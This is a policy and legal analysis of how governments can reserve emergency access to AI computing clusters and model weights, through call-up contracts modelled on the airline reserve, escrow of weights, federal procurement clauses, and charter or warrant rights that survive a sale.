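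The state should pay the running costs of its security features monthly. Most of the refund at stake in Pan Am's bankruptcy was money the government had paid in advance for fuel and related costs. The state might pay a smaller share of the original cost if the features help the developer win commercial customers. The military paid no more than half for aircraft whose owners planned to use the new cargo space in peacetime.

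> *Customers' jobs.* After receiving notice, the developer must save customers' work, move what it can to its other accelerators and erase customers' data from the block. It may rent out the block only under contracts that allow this interruption. The state must erase its own data before it returns the machines.

Section 9513 makes an airline put the military ahead of its other customers, but does not expressly protect the airline from those customers' claims. A cluster owner that promised the state priority could likewise face claims for breach of contract. Interruptible contracts with its other customers avoid most of that risk. While Title I of the DPA remains in force, the state could also issue the call-up as a rated order, which would give the developer the act's protection from liability.

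Customers will pay less for machines they might lose. A discount of 10 percent, or 25 cents an hour per accelerator, would cost the developer about $17.5 million a year on 8,000 accelerators. The state could cover this with a standby fee or enough ordinary business. The developer could reduce the cost by using these machines for its own research, which it can pause more easily than a customer's service.

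> *Rate and insurance.* The state pays $2.50 for each accelerator-hour made available to it, as measured by its own meter. A published rental index for the same type of chip resets the rate every quarter, but not during a call-up. If the state cancels, it pays the developer's actual costs, up to $2 million. The state insures the block against hostile attack for the whole contract and covers the developer's loan payments on it while a claim is pending.

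A full call-up would cost $43.2 million at the initial rate. CRAF negotiated its rates annually, but chip rental prices can change too fast for annual negotiation. The price of renting Nvidia's B200, for example, more than doubled in six weeks in 2026. If the market price rose from $2.50 to $4.95 just after a call-up began, the developer would forgo about $42.3 million over 90 days. It might therefore ask for a higher standby fee, or for a new rate halfway through the call-up.

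The meter and the limit on cancellation costs are meant to prevent mistakes the military made in the Gulf War. It paid about $303,000 for flights that never took place, because officials relied on messages that wrongly reported them complete. It also paid more than $6.2 million in cancellation fees, including $148,429.47 for a mission it had ordered and cancelled on the same day. Those fees were a percentage of a mission's price, regardless of what the airline had spent. A 35 percent fee on a full call-up of the cluster would be $15.1 million, even if the developer had not yet moved any jobs.

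The provision on loan payments adapts 10 U.S.C. 9514, which applies when an aircraft is lost under defence-related insurance. While a claim is pending, the Transportation Department may make the payments the airline owes to the aircraft's lessor or lender. Similar protection for the developer's 8,000 accelerators, which carry about $200 million of debt, would make the contract easier for a lender to accept. A US agency generally needs authority from Congress to promise open-ended compensation, so officials should confirm they have it before offering this clause.

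> *Drills.* The state may use all 8,000 accelerators for 24 hours once a year, at the normal rate and on two weeks' notice. It may not hold a drill during a call-up.

A drill at the cluster would cost $480,000 and would test the paperwork and clearances as well as the machines. CRAF went 38 years before its first activation, and some of its arrangements then proved inadequate. The military had planned support for airlines at foreign airfields only for Stage III, so it had to improvise that support. Its contracting staff were still processing orders by hand and could not keep up.

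The ban on drills during a call-up comes from another Gulf War problem. In February and March 1991, when the backlog of urgent cargo was at its worst, the military diverted 18 CRAF cargo missions to an annual exercise in Norway.

> *Duration.* The contract lasts five years, but a call-up under way when it ends may finish. If control of the block passes to anyone who does not take on these duties, the developer repays, under an agreed schedule, part of the $100 million the state paid for security features. Lenders and any other owners of the machines must also sign.

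Pan Am's aircraft were generally committed for 12 years, but five years is already a long time for chips. The repayment clause follows section 9513, but it protects only the state's money and may be worth little if the developer is insolvent. Lenders must therefore sign too. They should agree to let the state finish a call-up and to require any buyer to take on the contract. They will probably want something in return, such as the promise to cover loan payments.

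### Where clusters differ from airliners

Airlines had spare aircraft in 1990 because fewer people were flying. AI clusters run close to full load, and an emergency could increase demand, for example if companies needed more computing to defend against cyberattacks. A state should therefore expect fewer volunteers and plan to displace paying customers. Training runs can resume from a saved copy, but a hospital may need its AI service immediately, so the developer should put training and research on the reserved block and keep urgent services elsewhere.

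Government business may also be a weaker incentive for AI companies, which have plenty of commercial demand. It was not always enough for airlines. The military predicted that airlines in the modification programme would use their aircraft 15 percent more because of extra government work, but the average gain was about 3 percent, according to Wales. The military hoped for nearly 60 modified aircraft by 1990 and got 23. A site with available power may be a better incentive for a cluster developer than extra sales. The hypothetical developer already leases military land, so the state could have made the call-up a condition of that lease.

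A single cluster is also a riskier reserve than a fleet spread across many airlines. Even in CRAF, Pan Am's bankruptcy put more than 96 percent of the government's spending on modifications at risk. The state could spread the risk by reserving 1,000 accelerators at each of eight companies. That would work well for running a finished model for many users, because operators can divide the work between sites, but poorly for a large training run, which needs its accelerators closely connected.

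### Buying a fixed share in advance

The European Union's rules for AI gigafactories, which are very large AI computing sites built by partnerships of public and private investors, offer an alternative. Public funders help pay for the machines and in return receive a share of the computing time, which they can use even when there is no emergency.

The table compares this approach with the call-up for the hypothetical developer, assuming a standby fee of 25 cents an hour and counting the fixed share as a rental at $2.50.

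| Arrangement | Most accelerators at once | Accelerator-hours a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-up contract, not used | None | None | $17.5 million |
| Call-up contract, used for 90 days | 8,000 | 17.3 million | $60.7 million |
| Fixed share of 2,000 | 2,000 | 17.5 million | $43.8 million |
| Fixed share of 8,000 | 8,000 | 70.1 million | $175.2 million |

A fixed share of 2,000 accelerators provides slightly more computing in a year than one full call-up, at a lower cost. It displaces no other users and avoids disputes over what counts as an emergency. But it cannot provide 8,000 accelerators at once, and if the state had only occasional work for its share, much of what it paid for would go unused.

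The state could instead contribute to construction, as in a gigafactory. A 60-megawatt site costs an estimated $2.3 billion, so $100 million would pay for about 4 percent of it, or roughly 1,700 accelerators, before running costs. This would give the state more computing in ordinary times than spending the same money on security features, but less protection for sensitive work.

An agreement could also let the state save unused hours for an emergency. If the state left its share of 2,000 accelerators unused for a year, it could later run 8,000 for 91 days. But the developer would have to displace other customers to provide that many at once, so the contract would still need clauses on notice, customers' computing jobs and insurance.

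A combination like Britain's Voyager contract would suit a state with some regular work. The state could rent 1,000 accelerators permanently for $21.9 million a year and keep a right to call up another 7,000 for a standby fee of $15.3 million. In a year without an emergency, this would cost more than twice as much as the call-up contract alone, but government engineers would use the same kind of machines every day and could fix problems with software, clearances and network links before they needed the other 7,000.

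## Securing access to model weights that can be put to use

A call-up contract for a cluster provides the state with machines but no model to run on them. Officials can judge an agreement for the model by what the state would hold if the supplier stopped cooperating.

| Arrangement | What the state holds on that day | Can it keep running the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Its own data and a claim for breach of contract | No |
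| Copy on government systems | The weights and whatever else the supplier installed | Yes, until the licence or an access key expires |
| Escrow deposit | A right to get the weights from a third party once a release condition occurs | Yes, after release and installation |
| Perpetual licence to use and modify | Permission with no end date | Only if it also has a copy |

A hosted service can end quickly. According to HSF Kramer, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the export controls of June 2026, and Anthropic could switch its models off for everyone because customers had no copies. The government caused that interruption, but a supplier acting on its own could cut off service just as quickly.

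By May 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and four other companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The government does not necessarily control a model on a classified network. A cloud company may own the machines, and the weights may need a decryption key that the supplier renews. Officials should find out who holds that key and whether the software has to contact the supplier before it starts.

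A state is in the strongest position when it holds both a copy of the model weights and a perpetual licence to use them. Using a copy without a continuing licence invites a claim for compensation, while a state with only a licence has no weights to run. Developers guard their weights closely, however, so escrow may be the most that a state can get.

### What must come with the weights

Suppose the hypothetical developer's model consists of one trillion learned numbers, stored at two bytes each. The file is 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 25 of them just to hold the weights, and perhaps 32 (four servers of eight) to leave room for users' requests. The state's reserve of 8,000 accelerators could then run 250 copies at once, provided that it also had the following:

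- Inference software. This loads the weights, divides the work among the accelerators and produces the answers. Developers often write their own, and a public substitute may be slow or may not support an unpublished design.
- The tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered fragments that the model processes and turns its output back into text. With the wrong tokenizer, the model produces nonsense.
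- Configuration files. These record the structure of the model and the settings and standing instructions that the developer uses in its own service.
- Safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers.
- Documentation of known faults, test results and any software that belongs to someone else.
- Suitable chips. Software written for Google's AI chips will not run on Nvidia's without substantial changes.
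- Staff who have run this model before, or at least practised with it.

Safety classifiers are easy to overlook because customers never see them. Forrest (2026) explains in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that Anthropic's Fable 5 automatically passed some risky queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A government that received only Fable 5's weights would have neither the screening nor the older model.

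A state that wants to modify the model also needs the developer's fine-tuning software and some of the training examples. Without them, the state's engineers could still modify the weights, but they might damage abilities that the developer spent months building.

### Why a frozen copy loses value

A stored model performs a given task as well in its third year as in its first, but newer models overtake it. PitchBook estimates that a model's lead over competitors halves every six to twelve months, which would leave between 6 and 25 percent of that lead after two years. This matters little for summarising maintenance reports but a great deal for defending a network, because the attackers will be using newer models.

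The copy also needs maintenance. Its knowledge stops at the date of its training, although staff can supply current documents with each request. People find new ways around its safeguards, and the developer is usually best placed to block them. The inference software needs security patches and may need rewriting when the state replaces its chips.

### Commercial terms and defence data rights

The Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), treat commercial software differently from software made for the military. They also distinguish software from technical data, which means recorded scientific or technical information.

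| What the Pentagon buys | Source of its rights | Rights if the developer paid for development |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | The developer's usual licence | Whatever the licence grants |
| Technical data about commercial products | DFARS 252.227-7015 | Use within the government, but not to make more of the product; wider rights in operating and maintenance information |
| Other software | DFARS 252.227-7014 | Use on one computer at a time, backup copies and modification |
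| Other technical data | DFARS 252.227-7013 | Use within the government, but not for manufacture |

A model already on sale to the public would normally count as commercial. Under DFARS 227.7202, the Pentagon then has only the rights in the licence and must negotiate if it needs more. It may not require a seller to give up rights, or supply technical information, that the seller does not normally offer the public. Civilian agencies follow a similar rule. Leading developers sell access to their models' outputs but keep the weights, so their usual terms do not give the government a copy of the weights.

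For a model custom-made for the military, it is unclear whether the weights count as software. DFARS defines a computer program as a set of instructions and excludes databases from software. Weights are numbers that a program uses, so a developer could argue that they are closer to a database and fall under the technical data clause. If they do count as software, the standard limit of one computer at a time would be hard to apply to a model that needs four servers to run a single copy. The contract should expressly define the weights and permit their use on a whole cluster.

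The government's rights grow with its share of the cost. Under DFARS 252.227-7013 and 252.227-7014, it gets unlimited rights in work that it funds entirely. If both sides pay, it can normally use the work for government purposes for five years, and after that without limit. But a developer will usually have trained its main model at its own expense before contracting with the government. If the Pentagon then pays to retrain that model, the retraining may change weights throughout it, making it hard to say which part the Pentagon paid for.

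These clauses set the licence for whatever the contract requires a developer to deliver, but they don't themselves require it to deliver its weights. Officials therefore have to list the weights and the supporting items as deliverables. They should do so before choosing a supplier, while they can still compare offers, because it is doubtful whether the Defense Production Act lets them compel delivery later. They should also check the current wording of the clauses, since the government has been rewriting its acquisition rules.

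### Why march-in rights rarely fit

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal research money. In return, the funding agency keeps march-in rights under 35 U.S.C. 203. The agency can require the owner to license the invention to another party if, for example, the owner has not taken effective steps to put it to use or is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.

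March-in rights cover patentable inventions made in federally funded work. Companies pay for most frontier training themselves, and model weights are not in themselves a patentable invention. If a federal grant had produced a patented training method, the government could march in on that patent and have someone licensed to use the method, but it would not gain the weights that the developer had produced with it. The National Institutes of Health has repeatedly turned down petitions to use march-in rights over drug prices, so the power is hardly a quick remedy even for patented inventions.

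### The federal terms of 2026

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" instruction of January 2026 broadens what officials may do with a model while they have access to it, but does not by itself require a supplier to deliver weights or continue a service.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system on which military missions depend. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Read literally, the memorandum rules out an ordinary hosted service, because the supplier can always switch it off. A copy of the model on machines that the government controls would meet the standard if it needed no key from the supplier.

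But the memorandum is an instruction to agencies and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a supplier has no obligations under it until it signs a contract with suitable terms. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The prospect of losing a contract may persuade a supplier that wants government business, but it achieves little against one that has decided to leave, because ending the contract also ends the government's access.

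The same memorandum gives agencies 120 days to speed up the purchase of the newest models from several suppliers. This would reduce dependence on any one company, though several hosted services could still share the same terms or cloud provider.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, wrote three versions of its own AI clause. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful purpose, but only for the duration of the contract. The government would have used the model through "agreed-upon methods", so a company could have continued to offer only a hosted service. The draft also barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's policies, but did not require retraining or changes to the weights.

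*Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, expressed "grave concerns" about the draft, including its irrevocable licence. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to answer for its AI provider's compliance, even though its contract with that provider was a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. Because a reseller cannot grant rights it does not have, an agency that wants weights or a guarantee of continued service needs the developer's signature too.

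GSA's June draft limited the licence to the work described in each contract. It also stated that contractors need not disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractors' trade association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but wanted the provisions on data and intellectual property narrowed further.

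GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause gives the government a licence to use the model and overrides conflicting commercial terms (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). The developer keeps its underlying model. If the developer retires a version, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of learning of this and make best efforts to provide access to the successor (Legal 500, *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). This helps an agency plan a replacement but does not entitle it to keep the old version.

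The government also owns custom developments made for it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. But when the contract ends, the contractor must delete them, including any fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. An agency could lose fine-tuned weights it paid for because the officer forgot to do so. It should order delivery before the contract ends and check that the file works without the base model, because fine-tuning often produces a small add-on that is useless by itself.

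The government may suspend its use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It has no right to keep using the model after the supplier stops providing it. The terms may change, because GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its regulations and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

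### Pre-release access

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release. According to the Washington Examiner, the reviews cover cybersecurity, misuse and other national security risks. The reviews do not let an agency use the models for its ordinary work.

The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 apply to "covered frontier models", which the government will identify through benchmarks that may remain classified, according to Forrest. The administration had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who could see it.

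The European Union has a firmer right to test. Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act let the AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, as the British defence institute RUSI notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. RUSI prefers this published legal basis to an American threshold that outsiders cannot see. But the European power, too, is only for evaluation, and it gives the regulator no right to run the model for a ministry after the tests are finished.

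| 2026 measure | Right to use a model | Chance to test it | Right to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "any lawful use" instruction | Broadens the uses a contract allows | No | No |
| Pentagon's agreements for classified systems | Yes, under each contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| NSPM-11 | No, but agencies must seek secure terms | Orders new testing methods | No |
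| GSA's final clause | Yes, during the contract | Yes, on the system in use | Only to custom parts |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | No |
| Agreements of May 2026 | None reported | Yes | None reported |

### Escrow terms for the hypothetical developer

The draft below would let the state run the developer's model on the 8,000 reserved accelerators, or on its own machines, if the developer stopped serving it. The time limits and test scores are starting points for negotiation.

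> Within 30 days of signing, the developer deposits the weights and everything needed to run and fine-tune them. It deposits each new version within 30 days of offering it to customers. A Department of Energy national laboratory stores the encrypted deposit offline. The developer, the laboratory and a commercial escrow company each hold one part of the decryption key, and any two parts can decrypt the deposit.

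The developer and the laboratory can open the deposit together for testing. If the developer refuses to cooperate after a release, the laboratory and the escrow company can open it without the developer. A thief who broke into only one of the three organisations could not read the file. The Pentagon, the likely user, holds no part of the key, so it cannot open the deposit on its own.

> *Verification.* The laboratory rebuilds the system from the deposit alone, on isolated machines. The deposit passes if the rebuilt system scores within one percentage point of the developer's own service on agreed tests. The developer has 14 days to correct a deposit that fails.

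A deposit that nobody has tried to run may lack a file or a password, and the state would discover this only in an emergency. The developer's engineers may therefore watch the test but not help. A national laboratory is a reasonable choice to run the test because several of them run large computers for classified work and belong to a different department from the Pentagon. If the developer took part in a pre-release review, the scores from that review could be compared with the test's.

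> *Release.* The state may request the deposit if the developer stops the service for 72 hours without the state's consent, withdraws a version without offering one that performs at least as well on the same terms, or transfers the model to anyone who does not take on this agreement. The state may not request it after failing to pay, after an interruption caused by a government order, or because the developer enforced a usage limit in this agreement. The escrow company approves the release after two days unless the developer objects, in which case an arbitrator decides within five days.

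Without the exception for government orders, officials could force a developer to switch off its model, as the Commerce Department in effect did in June, and then claim the weights because the service had stopped. The conditions depend on what the developer does rather than on a bankruptcy filing, because American courts often disregard terms triggered merely by such a filing. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code may also help a licensee keep its rights.

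A disputed release could take ten days from the first hour without service, and installation would take longer. A state that could not wait could keep one verified copy loaded but locked on its own isolated machines. At $2.50 an hour each, 32 accelerators would cost about $700,000 a year. The copy would be more exposed to theft than one in offline storage, so this makes sense only for urgent missions.

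> After release, the state and its cleared contractors may run, repair and fine-tune the model for two years, on machines under government control. They may not sell it, publish it or pass it on. The usage limits still apply, and the safety classifiers stay on unless the developer or the arbitrator agrees to a change.

The state would gain little extra from a perpetual licence, since most of the model's lead is likely to have gone after two years. A fixed period should also be easier for a developer to accept.

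> *Security.* The machines have one outgoing connection, limited to 10 megabits a second. Two people must approve any access to the weights, and an inspector acceptable to both sides reviews the records every month. The state pays up to $240 million if someone steals the weights from its systems.

That connection can carry about 200,000 words a second, which is ample for text answers. Copying a 2-terabyte file through it would take more than 18 days. A thief who compressed the file to a quarter of its size would still need over four days, and monitoring should detect the traffic by then. The limit does not stop an insider from removing a drive, so access requires two people. The $240 million is the estimated computing cost of training such a model again. A leak could cost the developer more, but an unlimited promise would need authority from Congress.

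### The developer's objections

Each additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and developers have reason to doubt government security. HSF Kramer cites a June 2026 press report that Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. However, NSPM-11 orders agencies to help developers protect their models with threat intelligence, staff vetting and physical security for data centres. If that help covered a developer's own sites, the developer might be safer overall, but it should still insist on offline storage for any additional copy, because a theft would be irreversible.

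Misuse is harder to guard against. A developer that runs its own service can watch for abuse and suspend an account, but it can't monitor a copy on a classified network. Officials could remove the safety classifiers and use the model for cyberattacks or unlawful surveillance. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance but creates no enforceable rights, so the developer and the people under surveillance would have to rely on some other law in court. The draft therefore relies on an outside inspector, who can help only if cleared to see what officials are doing.

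Developers also fear losing their limits on how their models are used altogether. Once the state has a working copy, it could ignore those limits, and the developer could usually sue only for money, which may not be what it cares about. The government answers that officials accountable to voters, rather than a company, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. That is a serious argument, but it does not explain why a company should have to supply a tool for purposes it excluded from the sale.

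Escrow deals with this objection better than an immediate copy does, because the developer keeps its weights and its means of enforcing the limits as long as it provides the service. The drawback for the Pentagon is that this draft would not have resolved its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, because Anthropic could have kept refusing those uses without triggering a release.

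If no developer accepts such terms, the state can keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Because the weights are public, no supplier can withdraw a copy the state has downloaded. RUSI reports that some open models are approaching the leading closed ones on cybersecurity benchmarks, although the closed models still do better at the hardest work. Many popular open models are Chinese, however, and GSA's foreign-control requirements still apply when a developer publishes only a model's weights. Officials would have to choose and test the fallback in advance, with the same attention to software, chips and staff as for a model in escrow.

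## Keeping the rights when the company or the asset is sold

The call-up contract and the escrow agreement bind the developer that signs them. If its shares are sold, the developer is still the same company and still owes the state 8,000 accelerators. But if it sells the machines or the weights, the buyer owes nothing under either agreement unless it agrees to take on the obligations.

US courts make exceptions when a sale is effectively a merger, when the buyer is the seller's business continuing in a new company, or when the parties arranged the sale to escape the seller's debts. These exceptions might help the state against a shell company, but probably not against a large cloud company that paid a fair price.

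A share sale is safer for the state than an asset sale, though the new owners can still tell the company to sell its chips, or to break the contract and pay damages. The site may also lose its security clearance if the new owner is foreign, because clearance under US rules depends partly on who controls the company.

A company can hire an AI developer's staff and license its models without buying its shares or machines. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and paid the company a reported $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Inflection was still bound by its contracts but had lost most of the people who built its models. A state's contract should therefore treat the loss of most of the engineers, or an exclusive licence of the weights, like a sale.

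### Why a promise does not follow the machines

A promise about land can bind later owners, who can look it up in a public register before they buy. Most movable goods have no such register, and courts are reluctant to let a buyer's promise to the seller restrict everyone who later owns the goods. The printer company Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised not to reuse or resell them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not use its patents against a firm that bought the empty cartridges and refilled them. Any claim Lexmark had was against the customers who had made the promise.

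English courts have come closer to enforcing such promises in disputes over ships. In 1926 the Privy Council stopped the buyer of a ship from using it in breach of a charter the buyer had known about. But in *Port Line v. Ben Line* (1958), an English judge thought that decision was wrong. Port Line had hired a ship for 30 months, and the ship's owner then sold it to Ben Line and leased it back. The leaseback ended when the British government requisitioned the ship during the Suez crisis, and Ben Line collected the compensation. Port Line sued Ben Line for that compensation and lost.

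Even the 1926 decision would be of limited use for a cluster. It could stop a buyer from using the machines for something else, but it would not make the buyer supply the power, cooling and engineers that a call-up also requires. If the buyer knew of the contract and persuaded the seller to break it, the state might also sue the buyer for interfering with it, but would usually recover only money.

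The state is in a better position with model weights if it already has a copy and a written licence. Under US copyright law, a written non-exclusive licence normally survives a later sale of the copyright, much as a patent licence survives a sale of the patent. A promise to keep a hosted service running is not protected in this way. Because it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, the state should still ask the buyer to confirm the licence.

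### What can bind the buyer

The simplest solution is for the buyer to assume the contract in writing. The seller can promise the state that it will sell only to a buyer who assumes the contract, but if it breaks that promise, the state may have only a claim for damages. The state can ask a court to stop the sale if it finds out in time, so the contract should require at least 30 days' notice of any sale.

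Federal law generally forbids a contractor to transfer a federal procurement contract, but the government may recognise a buyer as the new contractor if it acquires all the contractor's assets, or all those used to perform the contract. Subpart 42.12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets out the procedure, called novation. In the standard agreement, the buyer takes on the contractor's duties and the seller guarantees that the buyer will perform them. A share purchase normally needs no novation, because the contractor has not changed.

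This procedure lets the government refuse a buyer but not force a buyer to take on the contract. Buyers usually ask for novation because they want the contract's revenue. They have little reason to ask for a contract that pays only when the government calls up the asset in an emergency, so officials should put the call-up duty in the same contract as regular, profitable government work. If the Pentagon uses an agreement outside the FAR, it must write its own transfer terms.

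Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted with minor variations, a lender's registered security interest in equipment normally survives a sale that the lender has not approved. The government could take the same kind of interest to secure the developer's duties, and file a public notice of it. The notice lasts five years, as long as the call-up contract, but the government may have to file again if the buyer is based in another jurisdiction.

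The hypothetical developer's existing lender would rank ahead of the state. Suppose the developer still owed the lender $1.0 billion and owed the state a $60 million refund. If all 40,000 accelerators sold for $1.03 billion, the state would collect $30 million. If they sold for $1.0 billion or less, it would collect nothing. The claim would not entitle the state to computing time either. It is useful mainly because a buyer will want the claim released before paying, which gives officials a chance to insist on the call-up.

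Congress could rank the government ahead of other creditors. H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, would require a first-priority claim, senior to all others, for any loan made under the act. But this would cover only loans, and private lenders would probably charge more if a later government loan could rank ahead of theirs.

A consent right lets the state approve or refuse a sale. It is strongest when it is written into the company's charter, because a charter can make an unapproved act void. A statute can go further and bind whoever owns the goods, as the Dutch Goods Availability Act does.

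### What the $60 million refund buys

Under a straight-line repayment clause, modelled on section 9513's rule for aircraft, the refund due on the state's $100 million of security features falls by $20 million a year over five years. If the developer sells at the end of year two to a buyer who refuses to take on the duty, three years remain and the state gets back $60 million. The parties should agree how to count part of a year. If the clause counted by the day, the state would get back $80 million from a sale at the start of year two.

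The refund fairly compensates the state for the unused life of the features, but it doesn't replace the reserve. If another site needed the same $100 million of work, the state would be $40 million short and would have no secured machines until the work was finished. A year's delay would use up a third of the contract's remaining term.

The state could instead spend the $60 million on renting accelerators. At $2.50 per accelerator per hour, that would pay for 8,000 of them for 125 days. At Amazon's autumn 2026 price of $5.97, it would pay for about 52 days, if a supplier had 8,000 connected accelerators available.

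The clause also lets the developer and its buyer pay to get out of the contract, at a price that falls every year. In year five they would owe at most $20 million. If rents rose as fast as they did in spring 2026, one full call-up at a fixed rate could cost the owner more than twice that. The developer would therefore have good reason to sell free of the duty during a shortage, when the state would find it hardest to replace the machines.

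A better clause would add the extra cost of replacement capacity for up to the 90 days a year in the contract. US courts enforce damages agreed in advance if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if they are a penalty. The money should come out of the sale price before the seller receives it, because a company that has sold its main assets may soon distribute the proceeds to its shareholders.

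### The golden share in US Steel

The most detailed recent American control right is in the charter of US Steel, which Japan's Nippon Steel bought in June 2025. President Biden had blocked the purchase that January after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury. President Trump ordered a new review and approved the deal on condition that US Steel issue a golden share. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, found no earlier case in which CFIUS had required one.

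The table lists the decisions that need the government's written consent under the June 2025 charter, as quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*. Any of these decisions made without that consent is void.

| Decision | Consent required until |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant | 18 June 2027 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | 18 June 2035 |
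| Cutting employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying promised investment | No end date |
| Changing the charter or name, or moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh or the legal home out of the United States | No end date |
| Making a material purchase of a US business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | No end date |
| Letting average spot prices over six months fall below 85 percent of a market index | No end date |
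| Taking direct financial aid from the Japanese government, with exceptions for commercial loans and research in Japan | No end date |
| Departing from the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade cases | No end date |
| Making material changes to US sourcing of steel and raw materials, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers | No end date |

The limits on plants don't apply to temporary idling or to events outside the company's control.

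While Donald Trump is president, the charter, which names him, requires his consent or that of someone he designates. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In November 2025, Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, delegated his power to consent to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade. He also used the share's right to appoint one director to appoint David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the government cannot transfer the share, which pays no dividends and carries no other votes.

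The veto had an effect within three months. In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, Illinois, and then reversed the decision. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) describes this as a use of the president's power. The White House said it had threatened to invoke the share (Transport Topics, 2025). No court had to decide whether ending slab processing counted as idling the plant. A company that expects to need the government's consent again will probably give way in such a dispute.

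If Nippon sells its US Steel shares, the veto stays in the charter and binds the new owner. If US Steel sells a plant before the relevant date, officials can refuse consent or make the buyer accept conditions first. But as Cooley and colleagues note, the golden share covers only US Steel and gives the government no say over Nippon's business elsewhere. A golden share in an AI developer would similarly not cover chips owned by a leasing company, as they are in Anthropic's financing with Blackstone.

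The charter gives the government no right to any steel. Similar terms in an AI developer's charter could let the government keep a cluster open and under American control, but it would still need the call-up contract to run anything on the cluster.

### Intel's warrants

The government's stake in Intel, the American chipmaker, looks larger but gives it less control. Under the agreement of 22 August 2025, described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of that date, the government would pay Intel $8.9 billion from two chip programmes for up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. The government has no board seat or right to information, as Intel announced at the time. It must vote with the board, except on proposals that would breach the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government.

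The warrants are the term relevant to a sale. They let the government buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. They expire in August 2030, five years after the deal closed.

If Intel sold its foundry while its shares traded at $40, the government could use its warrants to buy $9.6 billion of shares for $4.8 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. That gives Intel a strong reason to keep the foundry. But if the shares traded below $20, perhaps because the foundry was losing money, the government would gain nothing by exercising the warrants, and they would not deter a sale. Whatever the share price, the warrants don't block a sale or place any duty on the buyer.

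The government also gave up some conditions to get this stake. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for 27 August describes an amendment of that date that removed project milestones, most workforce requirements and the government's share of cash flow above agreed levels. The amendment kept limits on a change of control involving foreign entities of concern, on expanding production in certain countries, and on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities. If Intel breaks these limits, it may have to repay some or all of the awards. The limits are closer than the shares to what a government needs from an AI developer.

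The warrants could still be adapted for AI. The hypothetical developer could give the state warrants that the state may exercise only if the 8,000-accelerator block passes to a buyer who refuses the call-up. This would make escaping the contract more expensive in a good market, when the $60 million refund is too small to deter a sale. The state would need another safeguard in case the developer got into financial trouble.

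### The proposed limits on government shareholdings

Congress may restrict government purchases of company shares. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in the rare-earth miner MP Materials under section 303 of the Defense Production Act. The purchase put the Pentagon in line to become the company's largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 303 does not expressly authorise buying shares. Gillman's *House Defense Production Act Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* quotes Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, as supporting many of these investments but acknowledging that "little law currently exists" on them.

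H.R. 7688 would set these limits on shares bought under the act:

- The purchase may not leave the federal government with 15 percent or more of a company's equity.
- The manager of the Defense Production Act Fund must report to Congress that the company cannot get more private investment on commercially reasonable terms.
- Officials must send Congress the relevant documents within 10 days of the investment.
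- They must try to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.

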